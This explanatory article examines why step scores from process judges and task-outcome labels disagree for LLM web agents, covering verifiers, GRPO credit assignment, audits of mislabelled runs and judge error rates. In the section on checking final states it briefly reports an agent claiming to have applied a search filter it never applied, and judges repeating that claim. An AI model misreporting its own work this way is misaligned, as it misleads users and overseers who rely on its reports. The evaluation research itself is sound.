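# When step scores and task outcomes disagree in web agents

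## The two signals and the four ways they can combine

A web agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in a browser for someone, such as looking up an address, filling in a form or buying a product. At each step, the agent receives a view of the current page (a text outline of its elements, a screenshot, or both) and replies with one browser command, such as a click, a scroll or some typed text (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025, *WEB-SHEPHERD*). The browser executes the command and the agent gets the next view. A run, which most papers call a trajectory, is the full sequence of pages seen and actions taken on one task. The easy tasks that Kim and colleagues collected had a median of about five steps and the hard ones about 20, with some above 40.

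People who build or test web agents judge a run in two ways. An outcome label records whether the agent accomplished the task, usually as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A step score rates each action along the way, here with a number from 0 to 1. The two often conflict, and anyone who has to explain a failed run or train an agent on both signals then needs to know which one to trust.

### Where the ratings come from

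An outcome checker is the scripted rule, model or human that produces the outcome label. Scripts usually inspect the final state. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train their agent on OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks in which a script examines the machine after the run ends. A script for an online shop could look up the order and check that the product and address match the request.

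Model checkers vary in how much of the run they receive. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which concerns customer-support agents, gives its outcome judge the final answer without the steps and tells it not to treat their absence as evidence of failure. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier they built at Microsoft, which uses screenshots from the whole run to judge whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that this user would accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6 but not an extra warranty that nobody requested, so even a score of 1 or 0 depends on a convention about what counts as done.

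A step judge is a model that rates each action in a run. Developers call a model trained for this purpose a process reward model. One reason to use a step judge is that many web actions cannot be undone. Kim and colleagues point out that an agent cannot book eight non-refundable plane tickets and keep the best booking, so a judge has to intervene before the purchase. *WebOperator* (2025) therefore uses the instruction and the history so far to score several candidate actions before the browser executes any of them. Shang and colleagues instead judge each action after the run has ended, because its purpose may become clear only from the actions that follow it.

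Some step judges work from a checklist. Kim and colleagues' model, Web-Shepherd, first turns the instruction into a short list of subgoals. The subgoals are deliberately coarse ("filtering" instead of "filter A, then filter B") so that different routes through a site can satisfy them. At each step, the model writes feedback and then judges each item as "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". An item's score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" plus half the probability it assigns to "In Progress", and the step score is the average across items. Suppose the checklist for a purchase has four items, and the model assigns probability 1 to "Yes" for two of them, to "In Progress" for one and to "No" for one. The step score is then (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

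A score of this type should rise as the agent gets closer to its goal. Kim and colleagues plotted 30 successful and 30 failed runs, and found that scores rose steadily in the successful ones and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones. Despite this overall trend, individual scores can be wrong. One of the model's common errors was giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information one step later.

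### Two meanings of a step score

A high step score can mean either that the action was correct or that it raised the chance of success. The distinction is clearest in work on mathematical reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) separate models that evaluate whether the current step is correct from value models, which estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer later.

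They also found that a popular way of making training data confuses the two. A labeller takes a partial solution, lets a model finish it eight times, and marks the latest step as correct if any of the eight attempts reaches the right answer. But a model can recover from a wrong step, or spoil a solution after a right one, so the label partly measures the skill of the model that finished the solution. Training on these labels led to worse results on ProcessBench, a test of locating the first wrong step. A judge trained on about 860,000 solutions labelled this way had an average F1 of 40.1 (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions), while one trained on about 264,000 human-labelled solutions reached 56.5.

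In mathematics, at least, a step is either valid or it isn't. Web actions are harder to classify, as Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue. An agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back" and lose nothing but a step. An agent that has to log in before posting a comment must first leave the page where the comment belongs. Xi and colleagues therefore define step scores through the chance of success. Let Q be the probability that the run succeeds if the agent takes this action and then carries on in its usual way. The progress made by an action is

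progress = Q after this action − Q after the previous action

They train their judge on both Q and progress. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which concerns language-model reasoning, explains that Q alone can mislead because it combines the merit of the action with the merit of the agent's existing position. A pointless click on the last page of a nearly complete order would still have a high Q. Human reviewers sometimes use a similar standard. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), they look for the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially lowers the chance of finishing within the remaining steps, and they do not count harmless exploration as an error.

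Which meaning applies determines what a conflict can tell us. If step scores measure correctness, a run of well-rated steps can fail without any rating being wrong, for instance because the product sold out. If they measure progress, the arithmetic is stricter. The changes in Q add up, so on a site that responds predictably their total over a run must equal the outcome minus the chance of success at the start. For an agent that begins with an even chance, the total is +0.5 in every successful run and −0.5 in every failed one. A failed run whose progress scores add up to a positive number must therefore contain a wrong step score or a wrong outcome label. (On an unpredictable site, bad luck could also account for the difference.)

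Many judges blend the two meanings. Shang and colleagues' judge gives each action one label for execution and another for contribution, and a fixed table converts the pair into a number. A completed action that reaches a milestone gets 1.0, a completed exploratory action 0.4, a completed but redundant one 0.2 and a harmful one 0. A single number is convenient for training but loses information, since 0.4 can also mean a partly executed milestone. The step judge in *trajectory-judge* is among the stricter ones, with instructions to count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it the wrong way.

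### The four cases

The two signals can combine in four ways. In the table, a decisive error is the action that makes a run fail when it could still have succeeded, and exploration means actions the agent takes to find information it needs. A false failure is an outcome label of 0 on a run that succeeded, and a false success is a label of 1 on a run that failed.

| | Task succeeded (label 1) | Task failed (label 0) |
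|---|---|---|
| **Steps rated well** | The signals agree. | Conflict: a decisive error that the step judge missed, an obstacle outside the agent's control, or a false failure. |
| **Steps rated badly** | Conflict: exploration or recovery that the step judge marked down, a valid but unexpected route, or a false success. | The signals agree. |

Good execution that ends in failure is common. Rosset and colleagues' verifier judged process and outcome separately for runs by two agents on three sets of web tasks. In all six combinations of agent and task set, it rated more runs as well executed than as successful. The gap ranged from about 8 percentage points (79.4% against 71.0%) to about 24 (63.5% against 39.9%). The share of runs that were well executed but failed is at least as large as the gap, because any runs that succeeded despite poor execution narrow it. Part of the gap comes from the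 scoring rules, since an agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall keeps full process credit even though the user doesn't get the product. The figures all come from one verifier and include any errors it made.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports process errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search the web to answer research questions. That figure counts any run with at least one error, so fewer runs would have an average step score low enough to fall in the "rated badly, succeeded" cell. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers 1,000 runs of tool-using agents on 200 tasks, found correct and incorrect steps in both successful and failed runs, with a higher proportion of incorrect steps in the failures. The two signals are clearly related, but ranking agents by one may not give the same order as ranking them by the other. Qwen3-4B had the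 lowest task success rate of the models in that comparison, yet its step accuracy was relatively high.

### A running example

The following example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the calculations. A user tells a web agent, "Order the 27-inch monitor with free returns and send it to the office address." The shop lists four 27-inch monitors. One has free returns, but the returns policy appears only on the item pages, so the agent cannot tell from the list which monitor to open. A step judge rates each action by how directly it serves the next unfinished subgoal. The agent attempts the task four times.

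| Run | What the agent does | Step scores | Mean | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches, opens the right item first, adds it to the basket, orders to the office | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | Searches, opens three wrong items and goes back each time, then opens the right item, adds it to the basket, orders to the office | 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| C | Does the same as A, but orders to the home address; the judge misses this | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 |
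| D | Searches, sorts the list by price, opens three unrelated pages and never orders | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

If a mean step score of 0.5 or more counts as "rated well", each run falls into a different cell of the four-case table. The two signals agree on runs A and D and conflict on runs B and C.

The conflict in B depends heavily on how its steps are scored and how those scores are combined. Opening item pages was the only way to learn the returns policy, and A opened the right one first. If the judge had treated B's six detour steps as completed exploration and given each the 0.4 that Shang and colleagues' table assigns at the level of single actions, B's mean would rise from 0.36 to 0.60 and the run would also count as well rated. Multiplying the step scores together, as Zhang and colleagues do for a solution, gives B a 0, while using only the final step's score, as Xi and colleagues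 do, gives it a 1.0.

No such adjustment helps with C. Its step scores are identical to A's, so any formula that uses only the scores will rate the two runs the same. The judge missed the address, so only the outcome label shows that something went wrong.

### Training on the outcome alone

The same four runs show what happens when a developer trains on outcome labels and ignores step scores. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which lets the agent attempt one task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each run receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its group:

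advantage = (outcome label − mean label of the group) / standard deviation of the group's labels

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Shang and colleagues' version adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when all runs in a group have the same label. Every advantage in such a group is then zero, so the agent learns nothing from it.

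In the example, the labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each label is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. This is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, four, rather than three. A and B therefore get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, while C and D get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

GRPO then applies each run's advantage to every step in that run. All four steps of A and all ten steps of B receive +1, including B's six detour steps. All four steps of C and all five steps of D receive −1. In C, searching, choosing the right monitor and adding it to the basket receive the same −1 as ordering it to the wrong address.

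Several papers identify this as a weakness of the method. *ClawGUI* (2026) notes that an early misclick receives the same credit as a decisive final action, and *TACO* (2026) notes that a correct tool call is penalized whenever a later call spoils the answer. *TRIAGE* (2026) gives a shopping case much like C. The agent committed to the wrong product at the first step, ran two sensible new searches at steps 4 and 5, clicked the same wrong product again and failed after 11 steps. Plain GRPO gave all 11 steps negative credit, so the agent would learn to avoid both the wrong product and searching again after a mistake.

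The damage is smaller when the group contains a successful run that closely matches the failed one. A and C take the same first three steps on the same pages, so the +1 from A and the −1 from C cancel on those steps if training weights the two runs equally. Training then pushes only towards ordering to the office and away from ordering to the home address, which is the right lesson. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to diagnose failures. It aligns successful and failed runs of one task at a shared state and looks at where their next actions differ.

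GRPO, however, gets such a match only by chance. If a second run like D replaces A, the labels become 1, 0, 0 and 0. B's advantage rises to about +1.73 and C's is about −0.58. The agent's choice of the right monitor on the first try in C now receives a penalty that no matching run cancels, while each of B's detours is strongly reinforced.

One remedy is to build the comparison into the method. *ClawGUI* reports a test of GiGPO, a variant that groups steps taken from the same intermediate state and estimates each step's advantage within its group. On a set of mobile-phone tasks, the success rate rose modestly, from 14.5% with GRPO to 17.1% with GiGPO. Another remedy is to add step scores to the training signal, which would reduce the reward for B's detours and the penalty on C's first three steps. But it would also reduce the penalty on C's order to the home address, because the judge scored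 that step at 1.0.

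## Checking whether the outcome label is right

Step scores and the outcome label may disagree simply because the label is wrong. Two audits found that about one failure label in ten was wrong. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, human reviewers checked every failure of GPT-5.5 agents in four settings of 165 tasks each and changed 47 of the 468 failure labels to successes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five collections of web and desktop tasks and found that the agent had succeeded in 16 of them (10.7%). Neither audit covered runs labelled as successes, so they don't measure how often those labels are wrong.

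Checking the label also takes less work than checking the step scores, because a run has one label but may have 20 steps. The checks below cover, in order, the state the agent left behind, side effects, the rule that produced the label, and obstacles the agent could not have removed.

### Did the final state meet the request?

The best evidence is the site's own record. The WebArena-Lite reviewers used that first, followed by screenshots from before and after each action, the results of executing the actions, and the agent's final answer. The agent's running notes came last and could never override what the site showed. For run C in the monitor example, the check is to open the order and read the delivery address. It is the home address, so the label of 0 stands. If the order had gone to the office, but a script had rejected "Floor 4, 12 Mill Road" because it expected "12 Mill Road, Floor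 4", the label would be a false failure, and correcting it would remove the disagreement with the step scores.

Mismatches of this kind are common. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. The WebArena-Lite reviewers also found rules that missed a successful change to the site, and runs that reached a valid result but ended with an action the checker didn't accept. They still counted a run as a failure if the agent reached the right state but then undid its work or never gave the answer the user needed.

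The agent's own account is weak evidence of success. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent stopped after adding it to the basket, but a model judge concluded that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim. Screenshots help judges a great deal. When Dong and colleagues removed them, one model judge detected 8 false failures instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

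Human reviewers also make the opposite mistake by crediting a run because it looks methodical. An annotator for Rosset and colleagues initially accepted a run whose task was to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent had set the right filters and sorted by price, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Most steps in both runs would deserve good scores, but 0 is still the correct outcome label for both.

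### Were there unrequested side effects?

An agent can do everything the user asked and also do something the user didn't want. In the monitor example, a script that checks only the product and address would pass a run that ordered two monitors, or one that also signed the user up for a subscription. Detecting these unwanted actions requires comparing the account before and after the run, including its basket, orders, subscriptions and sent messages.

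Teams have different conventions for whether a side effect changes the outcome label. Lù and colleagues record side effects separately, so a run that buys the right product and several irrelevant ones can count as a success with a side effect. Rosset and colleagues almost always count such a run as a failure. The two teams could therefore label the same run differently without either making a mistake.

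Side effects are hard to list in advance. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who wanted to compare shipping options for a car part at two shops. The agent added the part to a basket, which no criterion written from the request covered, so their verifier makes a separate pass through the run to look for such actions. Lù and colleagues simply asked a judge based on GPT-4o mini to flag side effects, and only about 7% of its flags were correct. That is a small model from 2024, but the result is a reason to have a person confirm a flag before changing a label.

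### Is the rule or its stored answer out of date?

A rule that was correct when written can later become wrong. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for a company's chief executive, where the stored answer becomes wrong once the company appoints someone new. A script can also stop working when an application update changes the layout or internal data that the script reads. These problems are continual on live websites. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on 420 questions from WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that agents answer by navigating real sites, after excluding those whose reference pages had disappeared or no longer supported the stored answer.

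Other rules were wrong from the start. WebArena, the set of tasks from which WebArena-Lite was drawn, runs on self-hosted copies of shops, forums and similar sites, so its content doesn't drift in the same way. But *Surfer 2* (2025) reports a manual review that corrected wrong labels on 71 tasks. The review in *WebChoreArena* (2025) began with 229 WebArena tasks, out of 684, that agents based on three different models had all failed. About 134 of the 229 were faulty, 75 because of annotation errors, which included ambiguous instructions, and 59 because of problems with the evaluation. When several capable agents all fail a task, it makes sense to check the task for faults before examining the agents.

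How often a rule rejects good work depends on what it checks. Dong and colleagues found false failures in 5 of 23 recorded failures from WebArena, 3 of 23 from VisualWebArena (a version that requires reading images) and 8 of 57 from OSWorld. They found none among 24 from WorkArena, whose scripts check specific fields in business records. The samples are so small that these rates are rough, but they fit the idea that a structured record is easier to check than a free-text answer.

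Rules can also be too lenient. *Surfer 2* reports that for 176 WebArena tasks, the checker only required the answer to include certain text, which let some wrong answers pass. Lenient rules may be the more common defect elsewhere. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of official checkers for agent tasks outside the web, in which 91 of 158 surviving findings made a checker too lenient and 29 made one too strict. For example, a checker for an option-pricing task never compared one of the results that the task required. These counts are of defects in checkers, so they don't measure the share of runs that received a wrong label.

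When a rule and a model judge disagree about a run, either can be wrong. Wan and colleagues used a judge based on the Codex coding agent to assess about 1,000 runs from OmniGUIRewardBench, whose labels come from scripted rules. The judge and the rules gave opposite verdicts on 71 runs. A person re-checked these runs without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with the model on 48 and with the rule on 23. Always following the model would therefore have mislabeled about a third of them. The re-check covered only disagreements, so it could not catch runs that the rule and the model both got wrong.

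### Did something outside the agent's control block the run?

Rosset and colleagues separate failures the agent could have avoided (controllable) from those it could not (uncontrollable). Uncontrollable failures include a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out automated visitors), a login page when the agent has no password, a discontinued product and a restaurant with no free tables. Controllable failures include choosing the wrong product, making up information, ignoring an available filter and giving up after one failed attempt. A run that looks blocked to a reviewer may therefore be a controllable failure, because the agent may have given up at an error page that would have gone away on a second try.

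In Dong and colleagues' audit, 7 of the 150 recorded failures (4.7%) came from broken tasks. Five of these were among the 23 failures from AssistantBench. It sends agents to the open web, where they met broken search engines and CAPTCHA pages. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. *Surfer 2* warns that changes left by one WebArena run can also affect the outcomes of later runs, so a reviewer should check that the site was reset before the run.

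Dong and colleagues count these failure verdicts as wrong and add them to the 16 false failures to get their headline figure of 15.3%. Rosset and colleagues would keep the label at 0, because the user didn't get what they asked for. The second convention is more useful for resolving conflicts, as long as the record also shows that the run was blocked. The label is then correct, and the obstacle explains why good steps didn't lead to success. A developer who trains on such a run without that information would penalize the agent for a problem with the website.

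### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues built these distinctions into their Universal Verifier. Alongside the outcome label, it gives a process score from 0 to 1 that rates the whole run, unlike the step scores in the monitor example.

The verifier first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. It does this from the request alone, because an earlier version that wrote and scored the rubric together tended to fit the criteria to whatever the agent had done. The process score is then

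process score = points earned on the criteria that apply / points available on those criteria

The score counts only the criteria that apply, which matters when a request has conditions. In one example, a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct AirAsia flight on certain dates, and asks to be told if there are no such flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing which flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, so its score was 10/13, about 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the verifier would have dropped the third criterion and the same work would have scored 9/9.

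The verifier is also meant to penalize an agent only once for each mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name. It lost points for picking Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick but kept the points for correctly reporting Timberlake's net worth, even though the final answer was wrong.

To find evidence, the verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines only the most relevant ones. Wan and colleagues' tests of a different judge suggest why this helps. When they added other screenshots from the same run to the one that showed whether the task had succeeded, the judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61. F1 here combines the share of the judge's success verdicts that were right with the share of true successes it found. Adding meaningless images of the same size caused no such drop, so the competing content in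 the added screenshots was the problem.

The Universal Verifier then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose a claim that the agent made up. The verifier then checks for side effects and judges the outcome. Verifying a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

The widest gap mentioned earlier between good execution and success, about 24 points, came from a GPT-5-based agent on the WebTailBench set of web tasks. On the same tasks, the verifier rated 39.6% of runs by Microsoft's Fara-7B agent as well executed and 23.2% as successful, a gap of about 16 points. Blocked runs and the verifier's own errors both contribute to these gaps, but the errors may affect the two percentages more than the difference between them. If the error rates that Rosset and colleagues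 measured on a sample of Fara-7B's runs held for all of them, the true figures would be about 49% and 33%, still about 16 points apart.

### How often the verifier is wrong

To measure those errors, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of Fara-7B runs with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench. Outside annotators labelled another 106 on Online-Mind2Web, which consists of tasks on live websites, and at least two people judged each of these runs.

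The table compares the Universal Verifier with two older model judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the full list of actions. WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), extracts the key requirements from the request, selects relevant screenshots and reads the list of actions, but does not read the final answer. The false-success rate is the share of failed runs a judge labels as successes, and the false-failure rate is the share of successful runs it labels as failures.

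| Judge and underlying model | False success, 140 runs | False failure, 140 runs | False success, 106 runs | False failure, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o (original) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini (original) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

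The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. Giving the older judges a newer model made them accept fewer failed runs and reject more successful ones, and on the first set they did not match the Universal Verifier's rate on either kind of error. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not just from the model it uses.

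The verifier's figures probably overstate its accuracy. Its developers used the 140 runs to improve it, so that set is not an independent test. For the 106 runs, annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their labels. The table uses the later labels. Against the earlier ones, the false-failure rate was 0.62, twice the rate in the table.

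Annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. The verifier may have pointed out real mistakes, as it did in the Porsche run, or it may have led some annotators to change correct judgements, and the data don't show which. The reported rates also imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded by the later labels, so a false-failure rate of 0.31 amounts to five or six runs.

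### What the error rates mean for one label

The chance that a label of 0 is wrong depends on how many runs actually succeed, as well as on the false-failure rate.

If the Universal Verifier judged 1,000 runs, half of them successful, with the same error rates as on the 140 runs, it would accept 340 of the 500 successful runs and reject 160. It would accept 5 of the 500 failed runs and reject 495. Of its 345 success labels, 5 (about 1%) would be wrong, and of its 655 failure labels, 160 (about 24%) would be wrong. On the same runs, WebVoyager's original judge would produce 380 correct success labels and 225 wrong ones, so about 37% of its success labels would be wrong.

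The next table repeats the calculation for tasks where the agent usually fails and tasks where it usually succeeds. It assumes that a judge's error rates don't change with task difficulty, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

| Judge | Runs that succeed | Success labels that are wrong | Failure labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 20% | 6% | 7% |
| Universal Verifier | 50% | 1% | 24% |
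| Universal Verifier | 80% | under 1% | 56% |
| WebJudge, original | 20% | 57% | 10% |
| WebJudge, original | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| WebJudge, original | 80% | 8% | 63% |
| WebVoyager, original | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| WebVoyager, original | 50% | 37% | 30% |
| WebVoyager, original | 80% | 13% | 64% |

On a task the agent nearly always completes, most failure labels are wrong, even those from the best of these judges. On a task it seldom completes, most success labels from the two older judges are wrong. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with failure labels on easy tasks and success labels on hard ones.

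Step scores can further narrow the search for wrong labels. A failure label on a well-rated run is wrong more often than the average failure label if well-rated runs succeed more often than others and the verifier is at least as likely to reject a successful run when its steps look good as when they don't. If half of all runs succeed, the chance that the failure label on a run like C is wrong would be above 24% before anyone looked at the order. How far above depends on how accurate the step scores are.

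### The changing results on AgentRewardBench

In 2025, Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs by four agents on five sets of web tasks, and compared 12 model judges with those labels. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of each judge's success labels were wrong. The scripted rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%, so they missed almost half of the runs that the experts considered successful.

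The errors changed the ranking of the agents as well as their scores. On WebArena, the rules gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a success rate of 29.5% and the GPT-4o agent 25.6%. The experts put them at 33.3% and 42.3%.

Later judges have exceeded 70% precision. WebJudge with o4-mini reached 82.0% on AgentRewardBench, though with a recall of 47.8% it was about as strict as the rules. *An Illusion of Progress?* shows that its recall was much lower, at 17.3%, on the long office tasks of WorkArena++. Wan and colleagues' SeekJudge-9B, a much smaller model that they also use as a training reward, had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 79.2%. They tuned its final scoring step partly on AgentRewardBench labels, but when they kept the tuning and test runs separate, its F1 fell only from 76.6 to 75.9.

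Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the expert labels. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-check 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had labelled as successes, and the expert rejected 8 of them. In one of the rejected runs, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one pictured with a phone screenshot. Lù and colleagues report that these annotators agreed with one another on 89.3% of the runs that two of them judged. Wan and colleagues selected 278 runs because their outcomes were hard to determine, and an independent expert who judged those runs without seeing the labels matched 80.9% of the labels.

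## Checking whether the step scores are right

If the outcome label appears correct but conflicts with the step scores, the scores are the next thing to check. Researchers test a step judge by having people label steps and counting how often the judge agrees. The results depend heavily on which steps people label, and most labelled steps from recorded runs come from desktop and phone software, not websites.

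### Two tests on recorded runs

In *CUARewardBench*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2025) labelled only the steps that mattered most. They marked 182 good and 164 bad actions in 272 runs by seven agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. A good action raised the chance of success and a bad one lowered it, so the labels measure progress. The annotators looked for good actions that an agent would be unlikely to choose and bad actions that seemed reasonable. They largely left out redundant actions, which did less harm and were hard to identify reliably. Some bad actions come from successful runs and some good ones from failed runs, so a judge can't do well just by guessing the outcome.

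A judge that called every action good would be right on 52.6% of this set. GLM-4.5V, the best single model that Lin and colleagues tried, was right on 67.9%. It accepted 89.0% of the good actions, but also 55.5% of the bad ones. It judged 82.0% of whole runs correctly, so single steps were harder for it to judge than outcomes. Shang and colleagues later reported that GPT-5 judged 77.7% of the steps correctly. Only 48 of the 346 actions took place in Chrome, and some of those only changed browser settings.

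Wan and colleagues instead labelled every step of every run. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, has 278 tasks with one run each. About 500 of its 5,634 steps are errors. A step counts as an error only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result. A detour that the agent recovers from counts as correct. By this standard all six detour steps in run B of the monitor example are correct, although the judge gave them 0.

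Only 29 of the 278 runs are web runs, and the rest are from Android, Windows, Ubuntu and macOS. Wan and colleagues chose runs whose outcomes were hard to determine, so judges may do better on ordinary runs. Their independent expert re-judged only the outcomes, so there is no human score to compare with the step results.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged steps that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the judge flags.

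| Judge | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7 |
| Adaptive groups (Shang and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-27B | 30.6% | 57.2% | 39.9 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9 |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2 |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5 |

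For comparison, a judge that flagged every step would have an F1 of about 16. CUAJudge and OS-Themis do not normally rate steps, and Wan and colleagues added their own step prompt to both, so the low scores may not be a fair measure of either one. Shang and colleagues call their F1 the highest, but their comparison leaves out the SeekJudge pairing in the top row.

### What one low score is worth

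SeekJudge-9B finds 33.1% of about 500 errors, or about 165, and misses about 335. Since 44.5% of the steps it flags are errors, it must flag about 370 steps in all, about 205 of which are correct.

A good rating is also weak evidence that a step is correct. The judge leaves about 5,260 steps unflagged, and 335 of them (6.4%) are errors. The error rate across all steps is 8.9%, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance of an error by only 2.5 percentage points.

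The 205 false alarms are about 4% of the correct steps. If false alarms occur independently, a run of 20 correct steps has about a 56% chance of at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰). A single low score in an otherwise well-rated successful run is therefore common even when the agent made no mistakes.

It is also more likely to be a false alarm than the benchmark's precision suggests. Errors that harm the result should be rarer in successful runs, and the rarer errors are, the larger the share of flags that fall on correct steps:

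share of flags that are right = (recall × error rate) / (recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate))

The table applies this formula with a recall of 33.1% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Only the 8.9% comes from CUAStepBench, and the other error rates are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on successful and failed runs.

| Steps that are errors | Flags that are right |
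|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 8.9% | 45% |
| 20% | 67% |

If 3% of the steps in successful runs are errors, four out of five low scores in those runs are wrong. A low score in a successful run is therefore a reason to check the step, but not to change the outcome label or penalize the agent. Several low scores are stronger evidence only if they have separate causes. The six zeros in run B all come from one rule, that an action must directly serve the next subgoal, so they count as one piece of evidence.

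Requiring several judges to agree makes the verdicts more reliable but produces fewer of them. Lin and colleagues combined three judges (two models, one of them used with two prompts) and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. The reported rates imply that the judges agreed on about 156 of the 346 actions and that about 129 of those verdicts (83%) were right. A majority vote of the same three judges covered every action and was right on 69.7%.

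When all three judges agreed that an action was bad, they were right 85.1% of the time. But almost half of the actions in that test set are bad, so this precision doesn't carry over to ordinary runs, where errors are rarer. If the judges' error rates stayed the same on runs where 8.9% of steps are errors, only about 38% of their unanimous flags would be right.

### What the judge gets to see

A judge that rates an action before the browser executes it has to predict the action's effect. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of this type, which compares proposed actions using a text outline of the page. In one of the paper's failure cases, a user asked to see a to-do list on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. One proposed action clicked the To-Do List link and the other only moved the pointer over it. The judge chose moving the pointer as the safer action,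 but on that page it had no effect, which the next page view would have shown.

In another case, the judge chose an action that pointed to the wrong element on the page. The agent's explanation matched the request so well that the judge did not check the element's number against the outline.

A judge that works after the action can see whether anything changed, though it may not know whether the change was useful. Lin and colleagues compared a prompt containing the run up to and including the page after the action with one containing the whole run. Shang and colleagues report that, with the first prompt, GPT-5 accepted 92.3% of the good actions and caught 61.6% of the bad ones. With the whole run, it accepted only 64.8% of the good actions but caught 86.0% of the bad ones.

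Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to later steps, which can show that an action was a mistake even though it looked reasonable at the time. But the two prompts also differ in their instructions. With the whole-run prompt, the judge has to identify redundant steps, the first mistake and a better action, and looking for mistakes may make it stricter regardless of the evidence.

In SeekJudge, a model first describes in text how each action changed the screen and which element it hit. The judge reads this timeline of the whole run and can then ask questions about single screenshots for up to eight rounds. With the larger models, the questions raised the F1 on error steps from 38.7 to 45.7, so going back to particular screenshots seems worth the extra calls.

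### Scoring steps in groups

Shang and colleagues' adaptive-group method gives the judge the part of the run that belongs to one subgoal. The model Qwen3.6-27B does all the judging in five stages, and the method then combines the scores.

1. The model reads the request and the agent's written responses, and divides the run into consecutive groups of steps, each with one subgoal. It gets no screenshots at this stage.
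2. For each group, it writes down the state that the request calls for, the constraints to check and a sensible way of getting there. The agent may take another route if the result still meets the request.
3. It rates all actions in the group together, using the group's screenshots. Each action gets one label for execution (did it have its immediate effect?) and one for contribution (did it help with the subgoal?).
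4. It gives the group the same two kinds of label, based on the ratings of its actions and on summaries of earlier groups.
5. Once every group has labels, it reviews them together. A group that looked useful may turn out to have led nowhere.
6. The method converts each pair of labels into a number and multiplies the action's number by its group's number.

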